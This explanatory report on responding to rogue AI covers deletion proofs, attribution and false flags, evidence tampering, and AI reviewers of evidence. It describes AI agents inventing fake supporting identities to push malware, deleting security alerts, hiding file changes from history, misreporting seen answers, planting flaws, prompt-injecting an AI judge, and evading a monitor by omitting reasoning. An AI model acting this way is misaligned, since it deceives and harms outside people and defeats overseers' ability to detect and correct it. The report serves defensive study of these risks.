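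Even a perfect proof of deletion would cover only one device at one time, so it could not rule out that the AI had copied its weights elsewhere a minute before the test. A developer with a complete list of its own machines could test them one by one, but it could also wipe or destroy their disks. These proofs would be more useful for machines that responders can reach only remotely, but responders are least likely to know the memory size of those machines or control their connections. Rebuilding a compromised machine and checking its built-in software is a separate task.

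### Certified deletion with quantum states

Quantum mechanics offers a way around the copying problem because nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this to design an encryption scheme whose recipient can prove they have given up any chance of reading the message.

The sender, Alice, stores random bits in qubits, which are quantum systems such as single photons. She prepares each qubit in one of two ways and keeps the choices secret. Anyone who measures a qubit the same way it was prepared learns the bit. Measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the stored bit. Alice uses the bits she stored the first way to scramble her message and those she stored the second way as a check.

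To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the second way and sends Alice the results as ordinary text. If they match the check bits, Bob has almost certainly destroyed the bits he would need to unscramble the message. If he had measured every qubit in the first way to save those bits, he would have had a 1 in 2 chance of getting each check bit right, or 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 of them. Broadbent and Islam prove that cleverer strategies fail too. Bob has to send his results before he receives the key, because with the key he could read the message and still produce a convincing proof of deletion.

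Encrypting existing weights with a quantum method now would do nothing about earlier copies, and the weights are ordinary files that anyone who holds them can already copy. New models would also be hard to protect, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the decrypted weights can be copied like any other data.

Later researchers removed some of the original restrictions. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, and to senders and communication channels that are not quantum. According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), Bartusek and Khurana have designed versions that allow calculations on data while it stays encrypted. In principle, somebody could then run a model without ever holding its readable weights. But directly encrypting a 1-terabyte file with Broadbent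 and Islam's scheme would take more than 8 trillion qubits, far more than any existing quantum storage can hold.

### Evidence that would add weight

A rogue AI's claim that it has been destroyed can't settle whether a copy survives, so responders need evidence that would probably look different if one did. Suppose they are 60% sure that no copy survives, and they obtain access records from an independent party. The records have a 90% chance of looking clean, meaning they show no sign of a copy, if none survives, and a 10% chance if one does. Clean records would raise the responders' confidence to (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 93%.

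The best records are those begun before anyone had a reason to lie. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre and recording a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and the operator could not substitute different data without changing the fingerprint. The proposal is meant for checking international AI agreements, and nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

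Records like these could support a claim of destruction if they covered the model's whole life. If only 50 gigabytes had ever left the data centre, a trillion-parameter model could not have left intact, because 50 gigabytes is only 0.4 bits per parameter. But a much smaller model trained to imitate it might have fitted, and the taps would not detect someone carrying a disk out of the building.

Encryption could also help if the developer kept every stored copy encrypted and held the only key in secure hardware. Destroying the key would then make all those copies useless, including any that nobody had found. But a running model needs its weights in readable form, so responders would also have to show that the AI never copied them from memory.

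A developer that still has the original weights can test whether a supposed captor really had the AI. The developer sends a fresh random number and asks for a checksum calculated from that number and the weights together. Nobody could give the right answer without the weights, so a correct answer shows that the captor had access to a copy at that moment. This test is useful against a fake seizure like BlackCat's, but it does not show that the copy was the only one.

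If the AI itself claims to have deleted its copies, responders should ask where the copies were and when it deleted them. They can check the answers against payment records and the machine owners' logs, and search any location they did not know about. Even if every detail checks out, the AI may have left a copy off the list.

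## Planting evidence against humans or other models

A rogue AI could plant evidence to blame a person or another model for what it did. Nobody has documented an AI system doing this, but government hackers have planted evidence against other governments' hackers, and in July 2026 an AI agent invented people to vouch for its own malicious code.

### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides this work into three levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the attacker got in and what it did once inside. On the operational level, they ask what skills and preparation the attack needed, and who had them. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. The answers get less certain from the technical level to the strategic level, because a log can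 show how an intruder entered but seldom shows a motive.

Investigators usually begin with technical traces, which are most useful when they are rare. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and a spying program called Duqu shared code that was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably confident that the same people wrote both. Attackers also reuse servers and web addresses to save money and effort, which links their attacks. If they rented a server, its owner may have registration records.

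Working habits and language can also be clues to who carried out an attack. In 2014, US prosecutors accused five Chinese officers of hacking, and noted that activity on the officers' servers fell at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Because a program called Careto contained Spanish slang, researchers suspected that native Spanish speakers had written it. But Rid and Buchanan warn that both kinds of clue are easy to fake.

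The best defence against faked evidence is to use sources the attacker cannot reach. US investigators did this with Moonlight Maze, a series of computer break-ins that came to light in 1998, and eventually traced it to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. They combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, human informants and old aerial images, which they checked for signs that communications equipment had been added to suspected buildings.

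Some of these methods would work less well on a rogue AI. An AI does not need breaks, and it can write in many languages. Investigators may also not think of its motive. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how a test was scored. Investigators often make their case by linking an online name to a person, then the person to an organisation, but with a rogue AI, that person may be someone whose account it stole.

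### What a wrong answer costs

Responders can do some of their work, such as canceling a stolen key, without knowing who the intruder is. But they have to know that before they can decide whose machines to search, whom to arrest or which model to shut down.

If police mistake a rogue AI for a human criminal, they may spend weeks investigating a suspect while copies of the AI keep running. A developer that shuts down the wrong model cuts off its customers while the real intruder continues, and it might take a few quiet days as a sign that the shutdown worked. In July 2026, Hugging Face guessed wrongly which model was behind the attack on it while agents were still active at OpenAI.

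Investigators are more likely to blame the wrong party if they are short of time or already have a culprit in mind. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume that Iran directed them, although the evidence does not show it. A developer whose model is under suspicion would also have a reason to prefer a human culprit.

### Olympic Destroyer

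In February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, just before the opening ceremony. It shut down display monitors, the wireless network and the Games' website, according to ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018). Early suspicion fell on Russia, China and North Korea, as Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reported.

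The program shared pieces of code with several groups' earlier work. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* suggested that the odd mixture might itself be a sign of a false flag. Cisco Talos, a security research group, pointed out that the overlap could also be innocent, since hackers copy code from one another as other programmers do. It added that some attackers borrow features on purpose to mislead analysts.

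Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found evidence that looked much stronger. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a block of data that records the tools used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's data-wiping component completely matched those in earlier programs by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. It matched no other file that Kaspersky knew of, harmless or malicious, according to Security Affairs.

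Kaspersky's staff then investigated at a victim's premises in South Korea and found that the attackers' methods and apparent motives did not fit Lazarus. IT-Online reports that this made them go back and check each feature of the header by hand. The features did not match the code in the rest of the file. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus program. The forgery had fooled an automated comparison that looked only at the header.

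A Kaspersky researcher told SBS that he was certain somebody had planted the header but did not know who. The attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Kaspersky had previously seen a Russian-speaking group use, but Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, according to a statement listed in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

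### Turla's borrowed servers

An attacker can use somebody else's real tools and servers instead of forging evidence. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency jointly reported that Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, had obtained hacking tools from Iranian operators and used the Iranians' control servers to spread its own programs. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly did not know.

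A victim who examined the tools or traced the connections would have found real evidence of an Iranian operation. But the agencies noticed that Turla had scanned machines in at least 35 countries for Iranian back doors. Whoever had installed the back doors should not have needed to search for them. The back doors also gave Turla access to new victims, so misleading investigators may have been a side benefit.

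A rogue AI that uses stolen accounts could lead investigators to suspect the account holders, even without planning to. The logs would correctly show the account holder's name beside every action, and investigators would need other evidence, such as where the holder was at the time, to tell that someone else was using the account.

### Why planted evidence tends to fail

A forger has to make the planted traces agree with everything else investigators might find, including records the forger has never seen. In both cases, investigators compared the misleading evidence with something the attackers had overlooked.

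Evidence that is easy to plant should carry less weight, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a certain group is responsible for an attack. The group leaves a distinctive trace in half its attacks, and other attackers leave the same trace by coincidence in 1% of theirs. If the investigators find the trace, the probability that the group is responsible rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%.

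If there is a 10% chance that another attacker would plant the trace, the chance of finding it in somebody else's attack rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the investigators can be only 82% sure. Finding a second trace of the same kind could lower their confidence to 71%, because the real group would leave both traces only a quarter of the time, if it leaves each one independently, while a forger would plant both every time. If the second trace is instead an equally distinctive payment record that no forger could have altered, their confidence rises to more than 99%.

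These numbers are illustrative. The Olympic Destroyer header shows the same problem, since a perfect match is also what a copied header would produce.

Nobody knows how often false flags fail, because the successful ones can't be counted. A false flag may also only need to work for a short time. Kaspersky published its findings about four weeks after the attack, and a rogue AI could move its copies much sooner. An AI could read every public report about a group and patiently imitate it, but it would still have to guess what banks, intelligence agencies and other victims have in their records.

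Another company's AI model might be easier to frame than a person. A company that runs its model for customers can search its records for requests that match the attack and deny involvement if it finds none. An open-weight model that people run on their own machines would be harder to clear, because nobody has such records for it.

### The agent that invented its own supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it gave agents running on seven models a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these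 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, a summary of AISI's technical report, that the worst run lasted 34.5 hours. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the agent believed that the intended way into the simulated network was off limits. It searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words connected with the exercise and found a real but unrelated project. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting this project would get it into the network. It opened a GitHub account under a false name and proposed a change that fixed a bug but also contained malware.

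Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and warned the project's maintainer. The agent replied that its code did not download or run anything. It then used a second false account to say that an independent user had reviewed the code and found it safe. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its help.

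This nearly worked on Demir. He did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his own conclusion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Anthropic's Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

After Demir's warning, the agent edited its earlier posts and rewrote the history of its code. It claimed the malware was left over from private testing. AISI reports that it also considered continuing under a new identity. In the same run, it used invented names to send five file transfers, two of which carried malware. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

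The agent also left a message for other AI agents that looked like an automated notice, falsely claiming that the change had been approved. In another run, an agent left a working GitHub credential where anyone could read it. Agents in separate runs found it, took over the account and used it to leave one another instructions. When GitHub suspended the account, an agent appealed while pretending to be human, according to Gooding.

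Responders can infer little about the number of agents from the number of accounts. In the worst run, one agent used several identities, while in other runs several agents shared one account.

AISI's security staff discovered all this on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour. AISI could easily tell who was responsible because the agents were on its own machines and it had their transcripts. From GitHub alone, Demir and the maintainer could not tell that the two accounts had the same operator.

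The incident shows that an AI agent can invent people, make them support each other and keep up the pretence when challenged. The agent used these false identities to get its code accepted, not to frame anyone. None of them belonged to a real person, and the agent did not blame its malware on another person or model. The closest it came to attacking somebody's reputation was trying to discredit Demir's warning.

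### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

Mythos 5 sometimes described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained its behaviour. They recreated the moment just before it submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet so that nothing it did could reach real people. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

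With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. When they asked it separately about the same situation, it usually said an attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since it comes from the model's own statements and they know little about its training.

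Responders may not be able to settle an agent's motive by questioning a captured copy. AISI had the model, its transcripts and its full written reasoning, and still could not be certain what the agent had believed during the incident.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. Like Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 created false identities. It did so in 27% of its runs.

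The comparison between models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and several newer Anthropic models often suspected the exercise was testing their behaviour. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, ran the simulations and classified the results, including its own.

### Telling an AI from a human operator

Speed can show that an intruder is automated, but not that it is an AI agent, because ordinary scripts are even faster. The intruder at Hugging Face averaged more than two actions a minute, day and night, over five days, which no individual could keep up by hand. An AI agent is easier to recognise when it works quickly and also adapts to surprises, for example by reading an unfamiliar error message and changing its approach.

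Investigators who conclude that an AI was involved in an attack may still be unable to say which one. The AI Incident Database lists a cloud break-in from July 2026 that the security company Sygnia judged to be AI-assisted, but Sygnia did not identify a model.

A honeypot can directly test whether an intruder is an AI. In 2024, Palisade Research set one up with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person or a script would probably ignore. The researchers also measured how quickly intruders responded. Over about three months, they recorded more than 8 million attack attempts and found eight possible AI agents.

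That count could be too low, because this test misses agents that ignore hidden instructions. In the *ShutdownMod* experiments described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the hidden requests to stop, and Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none. If they responded to a honeypot in the same way, the honeypot would usually catch Gemini but never Qwen. An intruder that follows the hidden instructions is probably an AI, but one that ignores them may or may not be.

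### Telling one model from another

An AI model's wording and formatting can identify it. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the pattern survived when another model rewrote or translated the text.

Code has similar patterns. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) identified with 95.4% accuracy which of five models had written a program. They told apart two closely related models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 97.6% of the time.

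If responders can send messages to a running agent, they can also use its answers to identify the underlying model. *LLMmap*, a method Pasquini and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy by asking eight chosen questions.

These figures come from tests in which the right answer was among the options. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model, so a classifier that had to choose among public models would have named the wrong one. OpenAI's agents were identified through matching records rather than their style.

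Small error rates also become a problem in large searches. If a developer searches 10,000 customer accounts for one rogue agent, a test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent accounts will flag about 500 of them. The test can help decide which accounts to examine first, but shutting accounts down on that basis alone would be reckless.

Deliberate imitation is a harder test of attribution methods than rewriting. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) automatically changed the style of human programmers' code without changing what the code did. This reduced the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. The researchers could also make one programmer's code look like another's, as a false flag would require. Their experiment used code by human programmers and older classifiers, so it does not give a success rate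 for one AI model imitating another. But it shows that a forger can fool a method that is highly accurate on ordinary code.

### When people blame the AI

A person could also commit a crime and blame it on a rogue AI. An employee who stole data might say the company's AI agent took it, and a company might report a runaway agent rather than admit it had ordered a break-in. Responders would then search for copies of the AI that did not exist while the culprit destroyed evidence.

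The AISI incident suggests how easily this could happen. Anyone who found the GitHub credential the agent left in public could have used the account. Once investigators knew the account belonged to an AI, they might have attributed everything done through it to the AI.

A rogue AI is harder to distinguish from a human attacker if the human used an AI. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code agent to attack about thirty organisations. AI agents carried out about 80% to 90% of the operation. The speed and style of such an attack would correctly suggest that an AI was involved, but would not show who gave the orders. Investigators would need the agent's instructions to establish that, and the person who gave them has a strong reason to delete them.

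People who disclose an incident can also come under suspicion. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that after AISI's disclosure and similar ones by AI companies, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI's account is hard to dismiss as a stunt because GitHub confirmed some of the activity, and Demir had argued with the agent's accounts in public before anyone announced that an AI ran them.

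Investigators can check a claim that an AI agent was responsible by comparing its transcripts with the victim's logs. If the logs contain an action that appears in none of the transcripts, a person or an unrecorded copy of the agent may have carried it out. The comparison is useful only if neither the agent nor the person blaming it could alter both records.

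## Tampering with the evidence: anti-forensics that an AI could automate

Investigators can check a transcript against a victim's log only if at least one of the two is genuine. Anti-forensics, or tampering with the evidence, can corrupt both. AI systems have used some of these methods in tests and, very rarely, in a developer's everyday work. One deleted the security alerts it had set off, and another kept its changes out of a project's history. Nobody has documented an AI system tampering with evidence to defeat a takedown. Most of what investigators know about tampering comes from human offenders and their software.

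### What each kind of tampering leaves behind

Rogers (2006) defined anti-forensics as attempts to reduce the existence, amount or quality of evidence from a crime scene, or to make it difficult or impossible to examine. He divided it into hiding data, wiping it, obscuring the trail, and attacking forensic tools and processes. Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger expanded these categories in *Anti-forensics* (2016) after collecting 308 programs that could serve these purposes. Other researchers put falsified evidence in a separate category, which suits a takedown better because false records can send responders to the wrong place, rather than only leaving them uncertain as missing records do.

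Conlan and colleagues count privacy software that most people use innocently as anti-forensics, while other researchers count an action only if somebody meant to obstruct an investigation. An AI system's intentions are hard to establish, so responders can start by judging tampering by its effects, as the survey *AI Deception* (2025) does with deception. A log is lost whether an intruder wiped it or the company deleted it on schedule, although responders learn something about the intruder only if the intruder wiped it.

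Destroying evidence means removing a record, such as a log entry or a file. Copies often survive in backups or on the machine at the other end of the connection, and the deletion can leave traces too. Conlan and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Geiger, who tested six wiping programs and found that each left recoverable data and a pattern that an investigator could use to identify the program. *When finding nothing may be evidence of something* compares these traces to toolmarks, the marks that physical tools leave at a crime scene, and notes that nobody has good data on how often people use wiping programs.

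Lists of known programs are less helpful. Conlan and colleagues compared 2,780 files from anti-forensic programs with the US government's reference library of software and found only 423 (15%) in it. A program that an AI wrote itself would not be on any list.

Hiding leaves the evidence in place but stops investigators from finding or reading it. Encryption makes a file unreadable, and steganography conceals it inside another file, such as a photograph. The data still takes up space, so investigators can look for used storage that the visible files don't account for. A model's weights are hard to hide because they are so large. If each photograph could carry half a megabyte of hidden data, a 1-terabyte model would need two million photographs, while a password or a list of addresses would fit in one.

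Falsified evidence is harder to recognise than deleted evidence because nothing is missing. As with a false flag, investigators look for contradictions, such as a document dated before the program that produced it existed.

An attack on the investigator's tools makes the analysis fail, for example by exploiting a bug that causes the software to crash or skip a file. The original data usually survives, and a different program may be able to read it. If two programs produce different results from the same disk, investigators should find out why.

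Researchers have studied falsification most. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 papers and counted 42 on falsifying data, 29 on hiding it, 25 on attacking forensic tools or methods and 19 on wiping, with some papers in more than one group. Half of the papers are about data storage, such as files on a disk, and only three are about cloud services. The review covers papers up to July 2024, before AI agents were common. So investigators know much more about what survives on a disk than about what survives in a cloud account or an agent's transcript, where much of the evidence about a rogue AI would be.

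### What automation would change

An AI agent could tamper with evidence before anyone had copied it, while the intrusion was still going on. SANS, a security training organisation, estimates that AI attackers gain higher permissions and move between machines about 47 times faster than human benchmarks. The estimate covers only those two steps and comes from SANS's own analysis of other organisations' research, and SANS sells courses on the problem. An AI model has deleted alerts during a test, as described below, but rapid tampering by an AI in a real intrusion is still conjecture.

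It is also conjecture that an AI would benefit from cleaning up more consistently than a human. Suppose a human intruder cleans 100 machines, with a 2% chance of forgetting something on each. The chance of leaving at least one trace is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If an AI's error rate were 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Copies of one model running the same program would probably make the same mistake everywhere, so an investigator who found it on one machine would know what to look for on the other 99.

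An AI could also produce more false records than any person could write. Nobody has seen an AI deliberately flood an investigation with them, but the volume is realistic, since OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 without trying to mislead anybody. At one minute per entry, a person would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. With nine false entries for every real one, it would take about 73 working weeks. However, the more false entries the AI adds, the more likely it is that one contradicts a record it cannot reach.

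Human attackers already tailor false evidence to an investigation, as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer showed. AI agents have done something similar, but only against automated checks. For example, OpenAI's agents planned around the scorer they expected. There is no documented case of an AI reading responders' messages and planting the evidence they hoped to find. An AI with access to a company's email could do this, so responders should discuss the investigation somewhere else.

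### Deleted alerts and hidden changes

The best evidence of AI systems concealing their actions comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. The clearest case of an AI destroying evidence is in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026.

OpenAI gave the model a series of hacking exercises in an emulated network. In one, the model had to learn the network's detection rules and use them to avoid setting off alerts. Too many alerts at once would lock it out temporarily. The model set off enough alerts to be stopped. It then found a key that had been exposed by mistake, used it to get into the central system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the exercise.

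OpenAI describes this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying something similar, including by studying how the logging program worked, but did not succeed. It then failed the exercise in all 16 attempts. OpenAI does not report how many of the earlier attempts involved deleted alerts.

Evading detection was part of the model's assignment, so the deletion is better evidence of what it could do than of what it would do unprompted. OpenAI still found out because it had its own record of the run. A company whose only record was the alert system would have had a harder time finding out.

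Outside tests of the same model gave mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that it succeeded in 53% of challenges about evading defences, almost the same as the two earlier models tested. Apollo Research found low but non-zero rates of covert deception. It also scored the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research tasks, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. But Apollo had told the model to sabotage the tasks, and the tests did not directly measure whether it could hide the results under realistic monitoring.

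Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with a limited release, covers concealment that nobody asked for. The cases come from earlier versions that Anthropic's staff were using internally. It reports these frequencies:

| Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | Less than 0.01% of responses |
| Hiding an action the model appeared to recognise as forbidden | Less than 0.001% of interactions |
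| Clearly dishonest acts | Less than 0.0002% of responses |
| Trying to manipulate an AI judge | Fewer than 10 cases in early internal use |

In one case, the model found a way to edit files it did not have permission to edit, and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's change history. In what seems to be the same case, it designed its workaround to disable itself after running. It wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, a reason Anthropic accepts is technically plausible.

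Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity with tools that link patterns in its calculations to concepts. Patterns associated with strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the clean-up. The researchers acknowledge that one of their tools, which describes internal activity in words, can invent details. This kind of evidence is still useful when the model's written explanation is ambiguous.

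In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It accidentally saw the answer after writing a search that was too broad. It submitted the number without mentioning that it had seen the records, and gave a wider margin of error than it needed so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

The dishonest acts included planting evidence. When Anthropic's staff asked earlier versions of the model to find security flaws in a program, the model occasionally inserted a flaw and reported it as if it had already been there. This happened only inside a test environment. In a separate case, the model had been told not to change anything but tried to post a public comment, using a command that also printed a note claiming nothing would be posted. When the system blocked the command, the model said the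 attempt had been an accident.

Anthropic is fairly confident that these were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, not to pursue a hidden goal. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version. Clear cases appeared at a rate below one in a million among the transcripts it monitored from Claude Code, its coding agent.

These rates are probably minimums, because an automated system found many of the cases and would be more likely to miss a good cover-up. Anthropic says the model did not try to be subtle in any of the detected attempts to get around restrictions, but the monitoring may have missed subtler ones. Anthropic also warns that the rate could be higher in other kinds of work. A day of testing before staff began using the model as an agent did not catch the worst behaviour, which was found later during monitored use.

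Evidence from other models is less complete. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat better at concealing sabotage than its predecessor, but not enough to affect the decision to release it. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. The same month, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts after a student exposed its malware during AISI's hacking exercise, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. A low rate in everyday coding is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would behave in a long hacking task.

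### When an AI reads the evidence

Responders increasingly need AI to read their evidence because there is too much of it. SANS reports that the attacking agent in one incident issued about 20,000 commands. Its account is based on a July 2026 debrief by a company that, from the details, must be Hugging Face. The audience most often asked whether companies should have their own AI model for investigations, since a commercial model might refuse to help, as Hugging Face had found. SANS recommends arranging access to a model before an incident and checking it for hidden behaviour. The company acknowledged that it had not yet checked the model it used.

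If responders use an AI model to read the evidence, an intruder can also plant text in it to influence the model. A planted note might claim that responders had already searched a certain server. When the planted text poses as an instruction, the attack is called prompt injection.

The *ShutdownMod* tests, which used hidden stop requests, showed that some models are quite easy to mislead with planted text. The models were doing software work, but an AI investigator would come across such text in much the same way.

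An AI has also made real attempts to manipulate an AI reader. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview tried a simple prompt injection against an AI judge that had repeatedly rejected its work on a coding task, partly because of an error in the test. In its reasoning, the model identified the attempt as a prompt injection. Anthropic thinks this attempt would have been very unlikely to fool most models, and it found fewer than ten such cases.

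An AI investigator may favour the suspect even when no text has been planted to sway it. Anthropic tested this by asking models to grade how safely an AI agent had behaved in a transcript. It told them that the agent was either Claude or another company's model, although it was always a smaller Claude model. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded noticeably more leniently when it believed the agent was Claude. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant. The bias seems small in recent models, but the test measured only leniency towards a name. An investigator built on the same model as the rogue AI might also share its blind spots.

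Even without tampering, an AI reviewer can misread long evidence when it sees only part of it. Anthropic split the longest of 1,000 test transcripts into pieces and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look through the whole set for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming. Staff reviewed the 20 transcripts or pieces that Sonnet 4.6 scored above a low threshold, and judged that one showed behaviour related to deliberate underperformance. In two others, the problem was that Sonnet 4.6 had seen only part of the transcript, and in one of those it mistook the piece for an unfinished answer.

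Staff easily dismissed these false alarms because they had only 20 items to read. The cases that Sonnet 4.6 missed are harder to count because staff reviewed only the transcripts it flagged. Responders to a real intrusion may be in the same position, and an attacker could spread a suspicious sequence over enough material that no single piece looked wrong.

The SHADE-Arena test gives a better idea of how often an AI monitor misses harmful behavior. The model being tested has to complete a long ordinary task and a harmful secondary one without making the monitor suspicious. The monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads everything the model does, including its reasoning. Mythos Preview completed the harmful task unnoticed about 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Sonnet 4.6. The monitor wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless runs.

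The monitor did well partly because the older models wrote about the harmful task in their reasoning. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's advantage to leaving the task out of its reasoning. In a few training runs, researchers also found evidence that the model was considering how a grader would score its work without writing about it. Responders may recover an agent's commands but not its reasoning, which would give their AI reader less information than the monitor had. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often planted or missing text misleads an AI reading evidence from a real intrusion, so these tests are the nearest substitute.

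If an AI model summarizes the evidence falsely, responders need to know why. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces nonsense or misreports its source without gaining anything. Having an unrelated model read the same material may expose either problem, especially if investigators ask both models to cite the exact entries that support each claim. An ordinary program can then check that those entries exist. People should also read a random sample of the material that the models dismissed, because planted text helps an intruder most when it makes a reader skip something.

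The model that reads the evidence should not be able to change it, send messages or close the investigation. Then an instruction hidden in a log can at worst produce a bad summary, and responders still have the original log.

### Logs that expose later changes

SANS asks security teams whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their evidence, or only say that they had found no sign of it. To offer that proof, they need to have set up their logs before the incident. A common design works like this:

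1. A recorder outside the suspect's control notes each event as it happens.
2. It immediately sends the entry to a separate machine, called a collector. The collector accepts new entries but refuses requests to change or delete old ones.
3. The collector calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, from the new entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.
4. At regular intervals, it gives the latest fingerprint to somebody else for safekeeping.
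5. After an incident, investigators recalculate all the fingerprints and compare the last one with the copy held elsewhere.

The longer a log entry takes to reach the collector, the more time an intruder has to alter it. The intruder at Hugging Face averaged about 150 actions an hour. If a machine sent its logs once an hour, an intruder working at that speed could alter up to 150 entries before anyone had a copy.

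As a simplified example of how the fingerprints help, suppose a log records how many megabytes a server sends out each hour. Starting from 7, the collector gets each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new entry and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Data sent | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 MB | 7 × 31 + 120 = 337 | 337 |
| 2 | 950 MB | 337 × 31 + 950 = 11,397 | 397 |
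| 3 | 80 MB | 397 × 31 + 80 = 12,387 | 387 |

The collector gives the last fingerprint, 387, to an outside party. Later, an intruder changes the second entry from 950 to 50 to hide the large transfer. The calculation for that entry now gives 10,497, so its fingerprint should be 497, but the log still shows 397.

The intruder could correct the second fingerprint to 497. The third entry would then give 497 × 31 + 80 = 15,487, so its fingerprint would have to become 487. If the intruder changed that too, the log would be consistent again, but its last fingerprint would no longer match the 387 held outside. Deleting an entry would also cause a mismatch. The log would end in 527 without the second entry and in 397 without the third.

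The example uses a weak calculation so readers can check it by hand. A forger could defeat it by also changing the third entry to 980, which brings the last fingerprint back to 387. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different log that gives the same fingerprint.

The fingerprints show that somebody changed the log, but investigators need a second copy to recover the original entries. The fingerprints also cannot detect changes made before the collector calculated them, or rule out changes to entries added since the collector last sent a fingerprint outside.

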